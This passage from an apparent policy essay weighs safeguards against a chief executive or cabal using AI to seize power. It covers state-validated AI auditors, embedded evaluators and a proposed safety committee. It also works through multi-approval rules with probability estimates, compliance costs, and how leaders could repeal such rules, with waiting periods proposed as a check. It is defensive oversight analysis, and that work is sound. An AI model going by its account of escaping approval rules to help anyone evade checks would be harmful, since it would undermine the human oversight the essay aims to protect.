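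CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that TechNet, an industry group, objected to the audit requirement because private auditors would be making "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The bill's sponsor in the state House replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could do the work. California is trying to address the problem with new laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). If the state decides who is qualified, a company has less room to choose a lenient firm, though it can still choose among the qualified ones.

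Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and might notice things that an annual audit would miss. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators would be most useful against a cabal if an outside body chose them and had to consent to their removal.

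Hindustan Times reports that Trump was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, without saying who would be on it. Members chosen by the president might oversee company executives, but they would be a weak check on the president himself. If the courts and legislators from both parties also chose some members, neither a chief executive nor a president could easily fill the committee with allies.

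### Cost, delay and repeal

Every extra approver can cause delay. Suppose an urgent military order needs five approvals, and each official has a 90% chance of being available within an hour. All five will be available only 59% of the time. If any three of the five are enough, at least three will be available 99% of the time. But if each official has a 5% chance of being corruptible, the chance that enough of them are corruptible rises from about three in ten million to about one in 900. An army might accept the higher risk for air defence, where an hour's delay could be disastrous, but not for orders to send machines into its own capital.

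Safeguards also cost money and slow down research. Forethought warns that expensive rules are harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove, since he can cite the cost as a legitimate reason. A company that follows such rules may fall behind one that does not. Legal requirements reduce this problem by applying to competitors too, but the penalties may be too small to matter. According to CBS News, the Illinois bill set a maximum penalty of $3 million per violation, which is 0.6% of the revenue at which the audit rules start to apply.

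The most serious objection is that leaders can repeal the rules. If a chief executive needs two signatures to retrain a model but only his own to abolish the two-signature rule, the chance of abuse returns to 5%. Changing a safeguard should therefore need at least as many independent approvals as the action it restricts. A cabal that controls the body that made a rule can still repeal it, as Chile's junta exempted its own members from retirement.

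Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards, but not all. A company cannot cancel government oversight by itself, and a government may be unable to change limits that an AI supplier has built into its systems. Forethought also argues that some leaders might think of seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity, and that the safeguards could prevent such an opportunity from arising.

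A waiting period would make it harder for plotters to escape an approval rule by repealing it. If changes to the rule took effect only after 90 days and the company had to tell its regulator immediately, the regulator would learn of the repeal about three months before either a lone executive or a small group could act without the rule. This warning would be useful only if someone outside the company still had the power to stop them.
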